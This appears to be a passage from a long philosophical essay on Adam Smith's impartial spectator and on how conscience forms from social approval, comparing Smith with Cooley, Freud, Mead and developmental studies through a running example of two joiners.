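Scholars disagree about how much of the love of praiseworthiness Smith considered innate. In a 2009 book, Ryan Patrick Hanley called it "logically and temporally prior" to the love of praise, meaning that people must love praiseworthiness before they can love praise. He read Smith as answering Rousseau's concern that society teaches people to care more about seeming than being. Smith could answer this concern by supposing that nature had already given people a desire strong enough to resist that teaching.

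Sivertsen thinks this is almost certainly wrong about Smith. As he reads the book, we first look at ourselves from outside because we want other people's approval. Only then can we notice that people sometimes praise what doesn't deserve it, and we have to notice this before we can want to deserve praise. Hanley responded to a version of the criticism at a workshop in Oslo in 2015, saying that he would now write "lexically prior", meaning that the love of praiseworthiness should win whenever it conflicts with the love of praise. Sivertsen accepts this as an account of Smith's moral ranking, but points out that it doesn't explain how people come to want to deserve praise.

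Sivertsen also considers a weaker version of Hanley's view, in which both desires are original and neither comes from the other. Smith writes that nature "endowed" man with a desire to be what ought to be approved of, but he calls only the desire to please and the aversion to offending "original", not the love of praiseworthiness.

In a 2006 essay that Sivertsen discusses, Lauren Brubaker reads "nature" in a way that doesn't make the desire inborn. She thinks Smith sometimes uses the word for the processes that keep the species alive, and sometimes for mature human nature, which corrects those processes. Left to themselves, these processes reward an industrious knave and let a lazy good man go without, and people find this unjust. On her reading, conscience and the love of praiseworthiness grow out of natural sentiments but need judgment and reflection to mature. Once mature, they can oppose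 the sentiments they grew from and support a person who has lost everyone's praise.

Sivertsen's view is closer to Brubaker's and more specific about what changes. In Sivertsen's account, a person begins by predicting what others will think of him. When he finds that they sometimes lack the facts, he learns to ask what they would think if they had them. He then finds that even informed people favour themselves and their friends, and asks what they would think if they were impartial. By this stage, he wants the agreement of a spectator who is part of himself rather than anyone he knows. He still wants what he wanted at first, which is the pleasure Smith describes of finding that another shares his feelings. Sivertsen's title, *Love Redirected*, refers to this change. The love of praiseworthiness comes from the love of praise, but it can lead a person to give up the praise he used to want.

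On the learning account, good conduct becomes pleasant because praise has so often followed it. Sivertsen goes further by explaining why a person might come to distrust praise, and therefore defy it as well as do without it.

Yet Sivertsen's argument against Hanley shows only that the love of praise must come first, and one desire can be a condition of another without being its source. A person has to learn the alphabet before he can love novels, but he doesn't love novels because he loves the alphabet. Sivertsen's stages also have a gap. Someone who finds out that his customers know nothing about fixings may start to hold himself to a better standard, or may conclude that they are easy to fool. The joiner who hid his bad fixing behind a panel already knew that people can be praised for work that doesn't deserve it. Sivertsen needs something further to explain why one man comes to want to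 deserve praise while another just gets better at hiding bad work. Smith offers a possible explanation when he describes the love of praiseworthiness as a desire to be what we ourselves approve of in others, since a man with that desire who despises another joiner for cheating has a reason not to cheat.

The evidence from the different editions is also open to dispute. Sivertsen draws on both the second edition, where conscience takes much of its authority from public opinion, and the sixth (1790), where it doesn't. He follows Raphael in treating the revisions as changes of emphasis. Someone who thinks Smith had changed his mind by the sixth edition could accept Sivertsen's theory as psychology and still deny that it was Smith's final view.

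### What children do

Sivertsen turns to experiments on children to ask whether the love of praiseworthiness could be inborn. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that six-month-old infants preferred a character who helped another reach its goal over one who got in the way. In 2010 they reported similar evaluations in three-month-olds. Other researchers questioned whether the infants were making moral judgments. More recently, dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies project ran the helper experiment together and found no preference for the helper.

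Even on the more generous reading of the early results, Sivertsen thinks the infants were poor impartial spectators. In a 2013 experiment by Hamlin and colleagues, infants of nine and fourteen months preferred to see a puppet harmed if it didn't share their taste in snacks, for example if they liked green beans and it liked crackers. Older children are not reliably fair either. In another study, five- and six-year-olds would accept fewer goods for themselves if this left them with more than another child. Children begin to refuse an unfairly large share at about eight.

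Two further studies suggest that children know what is fair well before they want to do it. Tehila Kogut found in 2012 that five- and six-year-olds knew the norms of fair sharing but preferred to act selfishly. Seven- and eight-year-olds shared fairly without enjoying it, while nine- and ten-year-olds shared fairly and were pleased to. In 2013, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris found that children aged three to eight agreed that the norms applied to themselves as much as to others, but those under seven correctly predicted that they wouldn't follow the norms. The researchers inferred that children give the norm more weight as they get older, rather than becoming better at resisting temptation. Sivertsen reads this as the gradual growth of a love of praiseworthiness.

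These results count against the strongest version of the view Sivertsen attacks, that the desire to deserve praise is fully formed at birth. They don't show that the desire grows out of the love of praise, because a trait can appear late without being learned, as adult teeth do. The experiments on fairness, as Sivertsen describes them, measured how children divided things and how they felt about it, but not whether earlier praise had influenced either. A nine-year-old who shares sweets in front of a researcher may simply want the researcher's approval.

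Sivertsen uses "self-sympathy" to mean the ability to go along with one's own feelings and conduct as seen from the impartial spectator's position. He ends with a testable prediction that people who are better at this will have more moral autonomy, and so will act more readily on their own judgment when others disagree. Testing this would require a measure that separates self-sympathy from self-indulgence, since the boastful liar also sympathizes warmly with himself.

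A positive result would also be consistent with Brubaker's account, and even with an inborn desire that gets stronger with use. A study that followed the same children for several years would address the dispute more directly. If the love of praiseworthiness is redirected love of praise, the children who care most about approval at four should tend to care most about deserving it at ten, provided they learn to judge themselves equally well. If the two desires have separate sources, there is no particular reason to expect this.

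## How the impartial spectator is formed and how it judges

Whether the love of praiseworthiness is inborn or learned, a person who has it needs a judge of what deserves praise. Smith describes in stages how people acquire this judge.

Suppose two joiners, Reid and Moffat, quarrel over credit for a curved staircase they built together. Reid drew it and chose the timber. Moffat cut and fitted it, and when he was halfway up he realised that a tall person would hit their head on the landing, so he moved the turn by a foot. The local newspaper prints a photograph of the staircase and names only Reid. Moffat is furious, but Reid thinks the caption is about right.

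### From other people's faces to an inner judge

Smith's solitary man could not ask whether he was being fair, because he has no mirror for his character. In company, other people's faces would be his first mirror. Smith says he would find that people like some of his feelings and are disgusted by others, and he would begin to have feelings about his own feelings. In the same way, Reid learned as a boy, from the faces around the table, that his boasting was unpleasant to listen to.

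People judge others before they judge themselves. Smith compares this with how we learn about looks. Our first ideas of beauty and ugliness come from other people's appearance. Then we discover that they are judging ours, and we go to a mirror to see what they see. When Reid was an apprentice, he watched his master accept compliments on a carving a journeyman had made, and he despised the man for it. He wasn't thinking about himself. Years later a workmate told him that he was becoming like his old master, and Reid began to wonder whether it was true.

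The order matters because Reid formed his opinion of stealing credit when he had nothing to gain from it, and he now has to apply that opinion to a case in which he stands to gain. Smith thought it would be very odd if we judged our own conduct by one principle and other people's by another.

To judge himself, Reid has to divide himself, in effect, into two people, one who examines and one whose conduct is examined. In a 1759 draft, Smith called the second "the pannel", the Scots law term for the accused. He insisted that the two can't be the same in every respect. If the Reid who judges were the same as the Reid who enjoyed seeing his name in the paper, he would only enjoy it again. The judge must know everything Reid knows but have no stake in the result.

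Reid would learn something by looking at the matter from Moffat's side, since he never saw the weeks Moffat spent on his knees fitting treads. But Moffat exaggerates his own part too. Smith illustrates the difficulty with the view from his desk, where lawns, woods and distant mountains fill only a small window and seem smaller than the room. He can compare their sizes only by imagining himself somewhere about equally far from both. Our own interests look large for the same reason, and we can compare them fairly with someone else's only from the position of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us. Smith adds that habit makes this so easy that we hardly notice doing it.

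Suppose Reid thinks he did 70 per cent of the work and Moffat thinks he did 60 per cent. Smith's third person would look at what each man did. If Moffat has counted honestly and Reid hasn't, Reid's share is 40 per cent. A mediator who wanted peace might instead notice that the claims add up to 130 per cent and take 15 points from each man, leaving Reid with 55 and Moffat with 45, but that would reward whoever exaggerated more.

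The third person must also try to share the two men's feelings, because for Smith, approving of a feeling means sharing it. He can share Moffat's annoyance at being left out and Reid's pride in the design, but not Moffat's wish to burn Reid's drawings or Reid's contentment with the caption. If Reid is honest with himself, he ends up less proud and feels that he ought to ring the newspaper. He may not be honest, though, and Smith discusses at length how self-deceit corrupts the supposedly neutral view.

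### Practice on impartial audiences

Taking the third person's view also requires self-command, which people learn from some audiences better than others. Smith says a small child has none, and its nurse and parents are too partial to demand much. At school it meets children who make no such allowances, and it learns to limit its anger to what they will tolerate.

Adults in trouble go through something similar. A grieving man composes himself when a visitor arrives, and a stranger has more effect on him than a friend. A weak man soon loses his composure. A slightly firmer man keeps it longer but gets tired, and breaks down as soon as the visitor has gone. A man with long practice stays just as composed when he is alone. Smith says that such a man "almost becomes himself that impartial spectator", though even he has to struggle for composure in the first shock of a disaster.

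In the 1759 draft, Smith gave another reason people need an inner judge. Children begin by trying to please everybody they meet. They soon discover that pleasing one person offends another, and that even perfectly fair conduct upsets people whose interests it obstructs. So they imagine someone who is neither father, brother nor friend to any of the parties, and try to satisfy him. Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, points out that Smith dropped this story from the last edition and kept the one that begins with judging other people. The two stories are compatible, but only the discarded one explains why a person who wants approval would stop trying to get it from everyone.

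### The finger and the earthquake

Smith asks us to imagine that an earthquake has swallowed China and everyone in it. A humane man in Europe with no connections to China hears the news, expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps considers the effect on European trade, and sleeps as well as usual. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet the thought of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger would horrify him.

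Smith asks how people whose feelings are so selfish can act so generously. He doesn't think benevolence explains this, because the man in his example has too little of it to lose sleep over an earthquake that destroys China. His answer is conscience, through which the man recognizes that he is only one person among many and no better than any of the others.

So the third person's view corrects what people are willing to do much more than what they feel. Smith doesn't mind this, because he thinks grieving over people we can neither help nor hurt makes us miserable and does them no good. Reid may never feel Moffat's exclusion as sharply as he would his own, but he can still ring the newspaper.

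The example strongly supports the claim that feeling and conduct can differ in this way, but it gives weaker support to Smith's explanation. The man might refuse to trade the lives for his finger because he has learned that killing is forbidden, without comparing anything from a neutral position. Smith also claims that the world has never produced a villain who could consider the trade, which is too generous, since rulers have sacrificed a great many lives for things not much more important than a finger.

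### The two courts

In the 1790 edition, Smith describes public opinion and conscience as two courts. He says nature has made mankind the first judge of each person's conduct, but anyone can appeal that judgment to his own conscience, which Smith calls "the man within the breast". Public opinion has power over us through the love of praise, and conscience through the love of praiseworthiness.

Smith allows a person to appeal to his own conscience when the public has praised or blamed him for something he did not do or a motive he did not have. If a newspaper reader congratulates Reid on cleverly placing the turn, Reid should recognize in his conscience that the reader is admiring Moffat. If Reid corrects the caption only because Moffat has threatened him, he should get no satisfaction when people call him generous.

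In the draft, Smith says that the weak and the vain never appeal to the higher court because they have never learned how it works. They therefore can't do themselves justice when the world wrongs them, and he calls them "Slaves of the world".

The higher court of conscience is not entirely independent of public opinion. Smith admits that when everyone condemns a man loudly enough, his conscience wavers. Its verdict may stay the same, but it is no longer firm enough to give him peace. Smith compares conscience, "the man within", to the demigods of the poets, who were partly immortal and partly mortal, and says it shows its mortal side when ignorant people can shake it. He thinks a man condemned this way can find effective comfort only in a third court, that of God, who cannot be deceived.

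Suppose that Moffat's account of the work is accurate, but the whole town tells him he is jealous. After a month he begins to wonder whether moving the turn was anything special. Smith treats this doubt as weakness, but sometimes it would be sensible. Suppose Moffat starts out 90 per cent sure he is right, and each townsman's opinion is correct four times in five. One contrary opinion should bring him down to about 69 per cent. Ten contrary opinions should leave him with almost no confidence if each man had looked into the matter for himself. But if all ten are repeating the newspaper, they count as one opinion, and he should stay at 69. A good inner judge would therefore waver when many informed people independently reach the same verdict, but would be unmoved by how many people repeat a rumour or how loudly they do so. Smith is probably right that most people's "man within" is shaken by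 numbers and loudness alone.

### Elliot's objection

After the first edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Gilbert Elliot objected that a conscience formed from social opinion could hardly correct that opinion, because all its standards came from there.

Smith answered Elliot on 10 October 1759, in a letter included in the *Correspondence of Adam Smith*. He had started writing a philosophical letter, but decided instead to revise the book and send Elliot the revision. He wanted the new passage to confirm that our judgments of our own conduct always refer to the feelings of some other being, and to show that a virtuous person can nevertheless hold out against the disapproval of all mankind. He asked Elliot whether he had made virtue "sufficiently independent of popular opinion".

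In the draft, Smith argues that nature has established principles for judging other people's conduct. When the public follows these principles, the person it judges has to agree, because he sees the same thing when he puts himself in its place. When the public departs from them, he can't share its feelings, and if he has any firmness they affect him little. The person then turns to an imaginary judge who has no connection with anyone involved. But Smith concedes that this judge gets much of his authority from the public he overrules.

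The concession is less damaging than it looks. A pupil who learned arithmetic from a schoolmaster can use it to show that the schoolmaster added up a bill wrongly. Similarly, Reid learned from other people to despise credit-stealing, and he can use that standard to judge that everyone who congratulates him on the whole staircase is mistaken. Raphael and Macfie note that someone judging himself knows things about his conduct that real spectators don't, but may fail to overcome his partiality to himself. Smith's reply therefore works where the public is ignorant or has an interest in the outcome.

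The impartial spectator is less reliable where the public has bad standards. Suppose everyone in the town believes that the man who draws a staircase deserves all the credit and that fitting it is mere labour. A spectator who knows exactly what both men did and has no stake in the quarrel will still side with Reid. So will Reid's conscience, if he grew up there. Samuel Fleischacker, whose work Herold discusses, thinks this is a real failure in Smith's theory. The inner judge corrects people who misapply their society's standards, but takes the standards themselves from that society.

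Smith gave conscience its own motive in the 1790 edition, but this doesn't remove the problem, because conscience can still learn its standard from society. If Reid's town taught him to admire designers and overlook fitters, he may sincerely want to be admirable and never think of Moffat.

Herold defends Smith by pointing out that people do criticise their own society's standards, and that Smith himself rejected the common view of his time that the poor were poor because they were inferior. Herold's main argument is that sympathy, in Smith's sense, involves more than absorbing other people's attitudes, because it requires us to imagine another person's situation and so to treat him as someone with his own point of view. Smith also says that an injured man is enraged chiefly by how little the other person seems to have considered him. Reid can imagine fitting every tread and then seeing only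 his partner's name under the photograph. That would annoy him, though his town's customs give him no reason to be annoyed.

This gives Reid a way to question the custom, but only if he bothers to imagine Moffat's situation, and customs also influence whose feelings people bother to imagine. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. A conscience formed by society can correct that society on many points, but it has the most difficulty correcting the treatment of people whom the whole society has learned to ignore.

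### How ideal is the spectator?

Much of this dispute depends on what sort of person the spectator is. In a 1971 book, T. D. Campbell took him to be an ordinary bystander who knows what the agent knows. This explains how anyone could consult him, since we all know roughly how ordinary people react, but it also means that he shares the prejudices of his community.

Herold thinks Campbell has overlooked part of Smith's text. Smith writes that our judgments of ourselves refer to what the judgments of others are, what they would be under a certain condition, or what we imagine they ought to be. Campbell treats the third as another way of describing what people would think if they had the facts. Herold argues that Smith would then have had no reason to include it. He takes the third to mean that we can reject even the verdict of informed and impartial people if we would not share their feelings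 in their place.

The American philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer is at the other extreme. In a 1952 essay, Firth analysed moral judgments as claims about how such an observer would react. The observer would know every fact, be able to imagine all of them vividly, have no interests or passions of his own in the matter, and be perfectly consistent. Firth thought Smith might have held a similar view. An ideal observer would make no factual mistakes about the staircase, but Reid can't find out what someone who knows everything would feel, and Firth's conditions don't guarantee that two such observers would agree.

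Herold also denies that Smith's spectator is anything like this, since Smith requires only that the spectator be informed and disinterested. The spectator must be able to feel resentment on Moffat's behalf, so he can't be dispassionate. He must also be able to refuse his sympathy. The economist John Harsanyi, who claimed to be restating Smith's theory, proposed an observer who experiences everyone's feelings exactly as they do. If sympathizing with a feeling means approving of it, that observer would approve of Reid's vanity and Moffat's rage alike.

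The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in a 2002 essay and later in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), found something between the two in Smith. Sen calls impartiality closed when only the members of a society judge its arrangements, and open when people outside it must also be heard. He thought Smith's spectator was impartial in the open sense, and used Smith's example of infanticide. In ancient Greece, even the philosophers accepted the abandonment of newborn babies because everyone around them did. An Athenian who asked only what other impartial Athenians would think was unlikely to notice anything wrong.

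Sen's version best answers what remains of Elliot's objection. A joiner from a town where fitters sign their work would ask at once why Moffat's name was missing. The joiner might have prejudices, and he might not know what moving the turn involved, so Reid only has to consider his verdict and have an answer to it, not accept it. Smith's text partly supports Sen, because the draft describes the spectator as "meerly a man in general", and Smith never says that the spectator must come from the same society. But Smith doesn't say that we must consult foreigners either, so open impartiality is partly Sen's addition, and a useful one.

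### Does approval make conduct praiseworthy?

Plato's question about piety and the gods applies to all these versions. If the spectator approves of Reid's call to the newspaper because it is praiseworthy, then something other than his approval makes it praiseworthy, and the theory doesn't explain what. If the call is praiseworthy because the spectator approves, he seems free to approve of anything.

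Smith mostly takes the second option. In a paragraph that Raphael and Macfie single out from the 1790 additions, he claims that the only "precise and distinct measure" of whether a feeling is proper lies in the sympathy of an impartial and well-informed spectator. This isn't circular if we can describe the spectator without moral terms, as we do when we say that he knows what happened and has no stake in it. He also doesn't need to know who deserves credit before he reacts, because he imagines being in Moffat's place and finds that he would be annoyed too. Similarly, we can say that a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Their eyes might have been different, but that doesn't make the definition circular or let them choose which colour they see.

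The problem returns if we require the spectator to have good standards. In the draft, Smith calls him "candid and equitable", and if "equitable" means that he judges justly, we need to know what justice is before we can imagine him. Smith could appeal to the principles that he says nature established for our judgments, but then those principles determine what is praiseworthy and the spectator only detects it. A reader who doesn't share Smith's confidence in nature's wisdom would also want to know why those principles are good.

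Herold's reading does not assume a standard. Reid decides whether other people's judgment of him is proper by asking whether he would share it in their place. But the answer depends on Reid's own feelings, which his upbringing has shaped. He can compare them with Moffat's, the town's and an outsider's, but he has nothing else to check them against.

That is still worth doing. A joiner without a surface he knows is flat can test a spirit level by turning it end to end on the same spot. If the bubble settles in a different place, the level is wrong. Similarly, if Reid imagines changing places with Moffat and his verdict changes, he has caught his own partiality without needing a theory of justice. But if both men believe that fitting stairs is mere labour, the verdict will be the same from either side, and the test won't show that anything is wrong.

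## Conscience as an internalized audience in Cooley, Freud and Mead

In the early twentieth century, the American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley, the founder of psychoanalysis Sigmund Freud and the American philosopher George Herbert Mead each tried to explain, as Smith had, how an outside audience becomes an inner one. They disagreed about what a person takes in from that audience, and so about how far the inner judge can differ from the people it came from. Elliot's question to Smith applies to all three. Can an inner judge made from other people condemn the joiner for his hidden fixing while his customer praises the kitchen?

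### Cooley's looking glass

In *Human Nature and the Social Order*, Cooley (1902) used the term "looking-glass self" for the idea of ourselves that we get by imagining another person's view of us. We picture how we appear to him and what he thinks of that appearance, and we feel pride or mortification as a result. Cooley considers the imagined judgment essential, though he admits that a real mirror has nothing to match it. The same facts can make a man proud or ashamed depending on whose judgment he imagines, so he will boast to one acquaintance of a sharp deal that he would be ashamed to mention to another.

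Taken alone, this explains little beyond the love of praise. The customer sees a handsome kitchen, so if the joiner accurately pictures what she sees and what she thinks of it, he should feel proud. To feel shame, he has to picture a better-informed customer, as Smith suggests, or someone else.

In his chapter on conscience, Cooley repeats a remark by the French painter Dagnan, who said after the death of Bastien-Lepage that he would try to consider whether the dead man would have been satisfied with each new picture. The imagined guide may also be a distant friend, an author one has never met or a religious figure, and Cooley thinks it makes no immediate difference whether the guide ever existed. He also quotes the psychologist William James, who found that when he defied his own family and club he drew strength from the thought of "better possible social judges", who might not even be born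 yet.

So a joiner who trained under a strict master can look at the fixing through the master's eyes, and the customer's praise won't help him. Cooley mentions a good carpenter who feels remorse over a bad joint he has left uncorrected. He also notes that someone we find repugnant strengthens our sense that what he stands for is wrong. Praise from a notorious botcher might therefore make the joiner more uneasy than silence would.

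Cooley compares the mind to an assembly in which passions, habits and imagined people all have a say until it reaches a conclusion it can settle on, so an admired judge doesn't simply dictate the verdict. In his account, people feel remorse for wrongdoing because the thought of it doesn't fit with the rest of their thinking. A real audience can also change how a person judges himself, for better or worse. Confessing to someone of high character gives him a more demanding view of himself, but public disgrace can ruin him, because he may come to accept the degraded self that he sees in other people's minds.

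Some of Cooley's evidence comes from watching small children. M., a girl of nearly sixteen months, tried to claw her brother's face and got a frown and a scolding. Soon after, she did it again while her mother was some way off, then hung her head and looked guilty, though nobody had reacted. Cooley acknowledges that she may only have been remembering the earlier shame. A boy called R. cared little about blame, spent his days with blocks and a sand-pile, and seemed to have no moral sense.

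Two children are too few to prove much, and another of Cooley's examples fits his theory badly because, by his own account, it shows part of conscience working without an audience. A five-year-old on a visit took a sweet out of his mouth because his mother didn't want him to have sweets. Cooley thought the boy had adopted a rule and disliked breaking it, and that he neither feared blame nor vividly pictured his mother's disapproval.

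The part that does need an audience depends on whom a person includes. Cooley calls conscience "always a group conscience", and thinks that most injustice comes from never imagining the other man's point of view, and rarely from imagining it and dismissing it. He supposes that a Norman conqueror gave a Saxon's feelings no more thought than a farmer gives his cattle's, and he sees something similar between some employers and their workers. Reid's failure to notice Moffat's part in the staircase is a mild case of the same failure of imagination.

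Cooley departs furthest from Smith in recognising no standard of right above conscience. His imagined judges need only be people one looks up to, whereas Smith's spectator must be informed and impartial. Cooley observes that people who rely wholly on a master change their morals when they change masters. The joiner might have been just as faithful to a master who admired speed, much as Carol found it rewarding to do whatever Doris liked.

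### Ashamed before whom?

Philosophers still argue about how far shame depends on other people's opinions. Fischer's *Self-Assessment and Social Practices* discusses a case that the philosopher John Deigh took from Plato. Crito fears feeling ashamed when his fellow Athenians wrongly blame him for failing to get his friend Socrates out of prison. He rejects the charge, as Calas rejected his, but still expects it to hurt. Deigh infers that shame is often a response to others' low opinion of us and needn't involve falling short of our own ideals. The sociologist Thomas Scheff, who says he is following Cooley, treats pride as a sign that a social bond is intact and shame as a sign that it is broken or in danger. If shame were only that, the joiner would have no reason to feel it, because he and his customer are on better terms than ever.

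Fischer replies that personal ideals are often social themselves. Nobody could aspire to be a great lawyer in a country without legal institutions. Someone who feels pride in living up to an ideal of this kind thinks, in part, that he deserves respect from the other people who share the practice. The joiner's ideal of sound work belongs to joinery, so other joiners are a more suitable audience than his customer, and they would not respect that fixing. Fischer argues that someone who believes pride and shame concern our ideals can accept what the sociologists have noticed, but he doesn't offer independent proof of that belief.

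### Freud's superego

Freud's inner judge, which he called the superego, is much less reasonable than a fellow joiner. He described it in *The Ego and the Id* (1923) and *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930).

According to Freud, small children have no natural ability to tell good from evil. They depend on their parents, and "bad" means whatever might make them lose their parents' love and protection, so they fear only discovery. Freud refuses to call this fear conscience. He thinks that many adults never get past it and let themselves do any bad thing they want to, provided they are sure that nobody will find out.

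For Freud, conscience proper begins with identification, in which the child models part of itself, the superego, on a parent. He connects this with the boy's rivalry with his father for his mother's love. The boy takes in a command to be like his father, but also a prohibition on doing certain things that only his father may do. Teachers and admired public figures later add to the superego. Once the authority is internal, a person can't hide even wishes from it, so Freud thinks a person can feel as guilty about a wish as about a deed.

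Freud thought the harshness of the superego reflects how angry the child was as well as how its parents behaved. He agreed with Melanie Klein and other analysts that a child whose parents treated it very leniently can still develop a very strict conscience. The anger arises because parents stop a child from doing things it badly wants to do. The child can't act on its fury because it needs and loves them. When it internalizes its parents, it internalizes the anger too, and the anger turns on the child. Freud called this turning inward introjection, and psychologists later used the word for a motive they measure with questionnaires.

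Freud found support in the work of the analyst Franz Alexander, who had compared spoiled children with neglected ones. A child with an over-indulgent father can't easily direct its aggression at someone so loving, so it turns the aggression inward and develops an overly strict conscience. A child who grows up without love has no such reason to hold back, feels little inner conflict and takes its aggression out on other people. On this view, a strict conscience requires both frustration and love.

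Freud uses the same mechanism to explain why the most scrupulous people feel the guiltiest. Each time a man restrains an aggressive impulse, its force passes to the superego. The wish remains, and he feels guilty about that too. A man who has never hit anyone may therefore reproach himself more than a brawler does. Misfortune also makes conscience stricter. Freud thinks people experience fate as a substitute for their parents, so a calamity feels like a loss of love. They then search for their sins, though they were easy on themselves while things went well.

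An inner judge like this can condemn what an audience praises, since the audience's opinion hardly affects it, but it is bad at telling whether praise is deserved. If the joiner is tempted to hide a bad fixing, resists, and makes a sound one, Smith's spectator would allow him to be pleased with himself, while Freud's superego would still reproach him for the temptation. Or he may hide a bad fixing, think nothing of it for a year, and start losing sleep over it in the week that a bank failure takes his savings, though the fixing is no worse than before. He can learn very little about his work from guilt that rises with suppressed anger and bad luck.

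Freud's theory is also hard to test. It says that harsh parents can produce a harsh superego by example, and that gentle parents can produce one because their child has no outlet for anger except to turn it inward. Freud also allows for inborn differences, which could explain most of the remaining cases. He does predict that children who grow up without love will have weak consciences, but many other theories would predict that too.

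### Mead's generalized other

In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), Mead objects that Cooley starts his account of the self too late. Cooley builds the self on feelings such as pride, but Mead argues that people cannot be proud of themselves until they have learned to look at themselves from outside, which he considers a matter of thought before feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, this book, his best known, was compiled after his death from student notes and unpublished manuscripts.

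Children learn to see themselves as others see them by taking other people's roles. *Mind, Self, and Society* describes a small child at play who pretends to be a parent and then a teacher, without connecting one role to the next. A game such as baseball requires more, because a player has to anticipate what everyone else on the team will do and fit his own actions to theirs. Mead calls the organized attitudes of the whole group the generalized other. A dog with a bone will fight any other dog that tries to take it, but a man who says "this is my property" appeals to an attitude that everyone in his community shares, himself included.

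Mead's account improves on Cooley's in one respect, since the joiner no longer needs to have had an admirable master. He has learned what buying and selling a kitchen involves for both buyer and seller, including the expectation that the cabinets will stay on the wall. His customer shares that expectation, so when she praises this kitchen she is unknowingly going against her own standards. He can therefore condemn the way the cabinets are fixed using only what he learned from people like her.

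But the generalized other need not be impartial. One of Mead's examples is a man who takes on the attitudes of his whole political party towards everyone outside it. He has gone beyond his private point of view but is still on one side of a quarrel. Smith's spectator would have to stand outside the party as well.

Mead's answer to this kind of limitation is that people can talk back. He calls the community's attitudes that a person has internalized the "me", and the person's response to them the "I". He compares the "me" to a Freudian censor because it determines what sort of expression can take place. But Mead's person can argue with the community, while Freud's guilty man can do little except suffer. *Mind, Self, and Society* describes this reply as new even to the person making it, much as a scientist doesn't have a hypothesis until it occurs to him. His neighbours may change their minds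 once he has had his "day in court".

Mead thinks a person whose entire community disapproves of him can hold out only by imagining a "higher sort of community" that outvotes it. The imagined community may include the dead and the unborn, and its members have rights that the actual community restricts. If Moffat's town looked down on fitters, he could appeal to people who don't.

It is less clear that Reid would. Mead's dissenters are mostly in conflict with their community, which gives them a strong reason to look for a better one. Reid could imagine the larger community as easily as Moffat could, but he has the town's applause, and nothing in Mead's account would prompt him to try. Smith at least gives him a motive, because a man who wants to deserve applause has a reason to check whether he does.

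*The Social Philosophy of George Herbert Mead* (1931) made much the same objection to Mead as Elliot had made to Smith: the self Mead describes is no more ethical than the community that produces it. The appeal to a larger community only partly answers this, because the dissenter decides for himself who belongs to it and what they think, so a crank can appeal to posterity as confidently as a reformer can. The "I" doesn't help much either, since Mead's examples of it include a man who gets so worked up that he forgets his manners and becomes violent. Consulting foreigners, as Sen wanted people to do, has an advantage over appealing to an imagined community, because foreigners are real people who may disagree.

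### What people take in

Cooley and Mead both assume that people's views of themselves come largely from other people. J. Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman (1979), in *Symbolic Interactionist View of Self-Concept*, reviewed more than fifty relevant studies. They found that people's views of themselves agreed well with how they thought others saw them, but showed no consistent agreement with how others actually saw them.

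Cooley could accept this, since he said that the judgment was imagined. But the results would look the same if people first decided what they thought of themselves and then assumed that everyone agreed. David Kenny and Bella DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, concluded that this is mostly what happens. People inferred how others saw them from how they saw themselves, and they overestimated how similarly different acquaintances saw them. But Erika Carlson, Simine Vazire and Michael Furr (2011), in *Meta-Insight*, found that people have some idea of where their reputation differs from their own opinion of themselves.

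If people mostly see in Cooley's looking glass what they already believe about themselves, then the inner audience is more independent of the real one than he supposed. This independence doesn't help the joiner, because he thinks well of himself and so will picture his old master nodding at the panel.

Mark Baldwin, Suzanne Carrell and David Lopez (1990), in *Priming Relationship Schemas*, tried to influence the inner audience by flashing pictures of faces too briefly for people to recognise. Psychology graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after the scowling face of a senior figure in their department than after another person's approving face. In a separate experiment, Catholic women who had read a sexually permissive passage rated themselves lower after a disapproving picture of the Pope, but not after one of a disapproving stranger.

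The difference between the Pope and the stranger fits Cooley's claim that it matters whose judgment we imagine. But both experiments were small, and many priming effects from that period did not replicate in larger studies by other laboratories. This one needs a large, successful replication before anyone should rely on it. Even if the effect is real, it is evidence that imagined disapproval can lower people's opinion of their work regardless of its quality, since seeing a scowl does not change the research idea being judged.

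Better evidence about how children adopt a standard comes from the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska. In her studies, mothers asked young children to put toys away or to leave some attractive toys alone. Children who showed what she called committed compliance obeyed willingly and without reminders, while those who showed situational compliance cooperated only while their mothers kept prompting them. Kochanska and Nazan Aksan used this distinction in a 1995 study of 103 children aged 26 to 41 months. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (2001), Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. Children with more committed compliance also tended to keep to their mother's rule when they were alone with the forbidden toys, but situational compliance had no such link.

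In the 1995 study, committed compliance was more common where mother and child enjoyed being together, and in this line of research forceful discipline has tended to go with weaker internalization. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that children take in their parents' severity, and better with the part of Freud's theory in which the child has to love the authority before taking it in. But temperament could explain some of the pattern, because being easy-going may make a child good company and also more willing to tidy up and leave the toys alone. Following the same children for years helps show what came first, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

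Ross Thompson, a developmental psychologist who has reviewed the research on conscience several times, also treats close relationships as central to conscience. He says preschool children learn standards by cooperating with their parents and talking with them about feelings and about what happened when someone misbehaved. Fear of punishment matters much less in his account than in Freud's.

Kochanska's studies of children left alone with forbidden toys resemble the case of the joiner whose work nobody sees, because the children have no audience. They are less relevant to the joiner whose customer praises bad work. To study that case, researchers could find children who had shoved toys under the sofa instead of putting them away, have their mothers come in and admire the tidy room, and record whether the children looked pleased or uneasy. If committed compliance goes with an inner judge like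 the one Smith described, the children who usually show the most of it should enjoy that praise the least.

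## Introjected and identified motives in self-determination theory

When the children in Kochanska's studies left the forbidden toys alone with nobody watching, some may have agreed with their mothers' rule, while others may only have dreaded how they would feel if they broke it. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, treats these as different motives. Both kinds of children have taken in a standard from someone else, but only those who agree with it have accepted it as their own.

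### From obeying a rule to endorsing it

Suppose a master joiner requires every cabinet to be screwed into solid timber. An apprentice who complies only because his master checks is under external regulation, and he will stop complying when his master no longer checks. *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (Assor, Roth and Deci, 2004) describes three further grades of regulation, based on how fully a person has internalized a rule.

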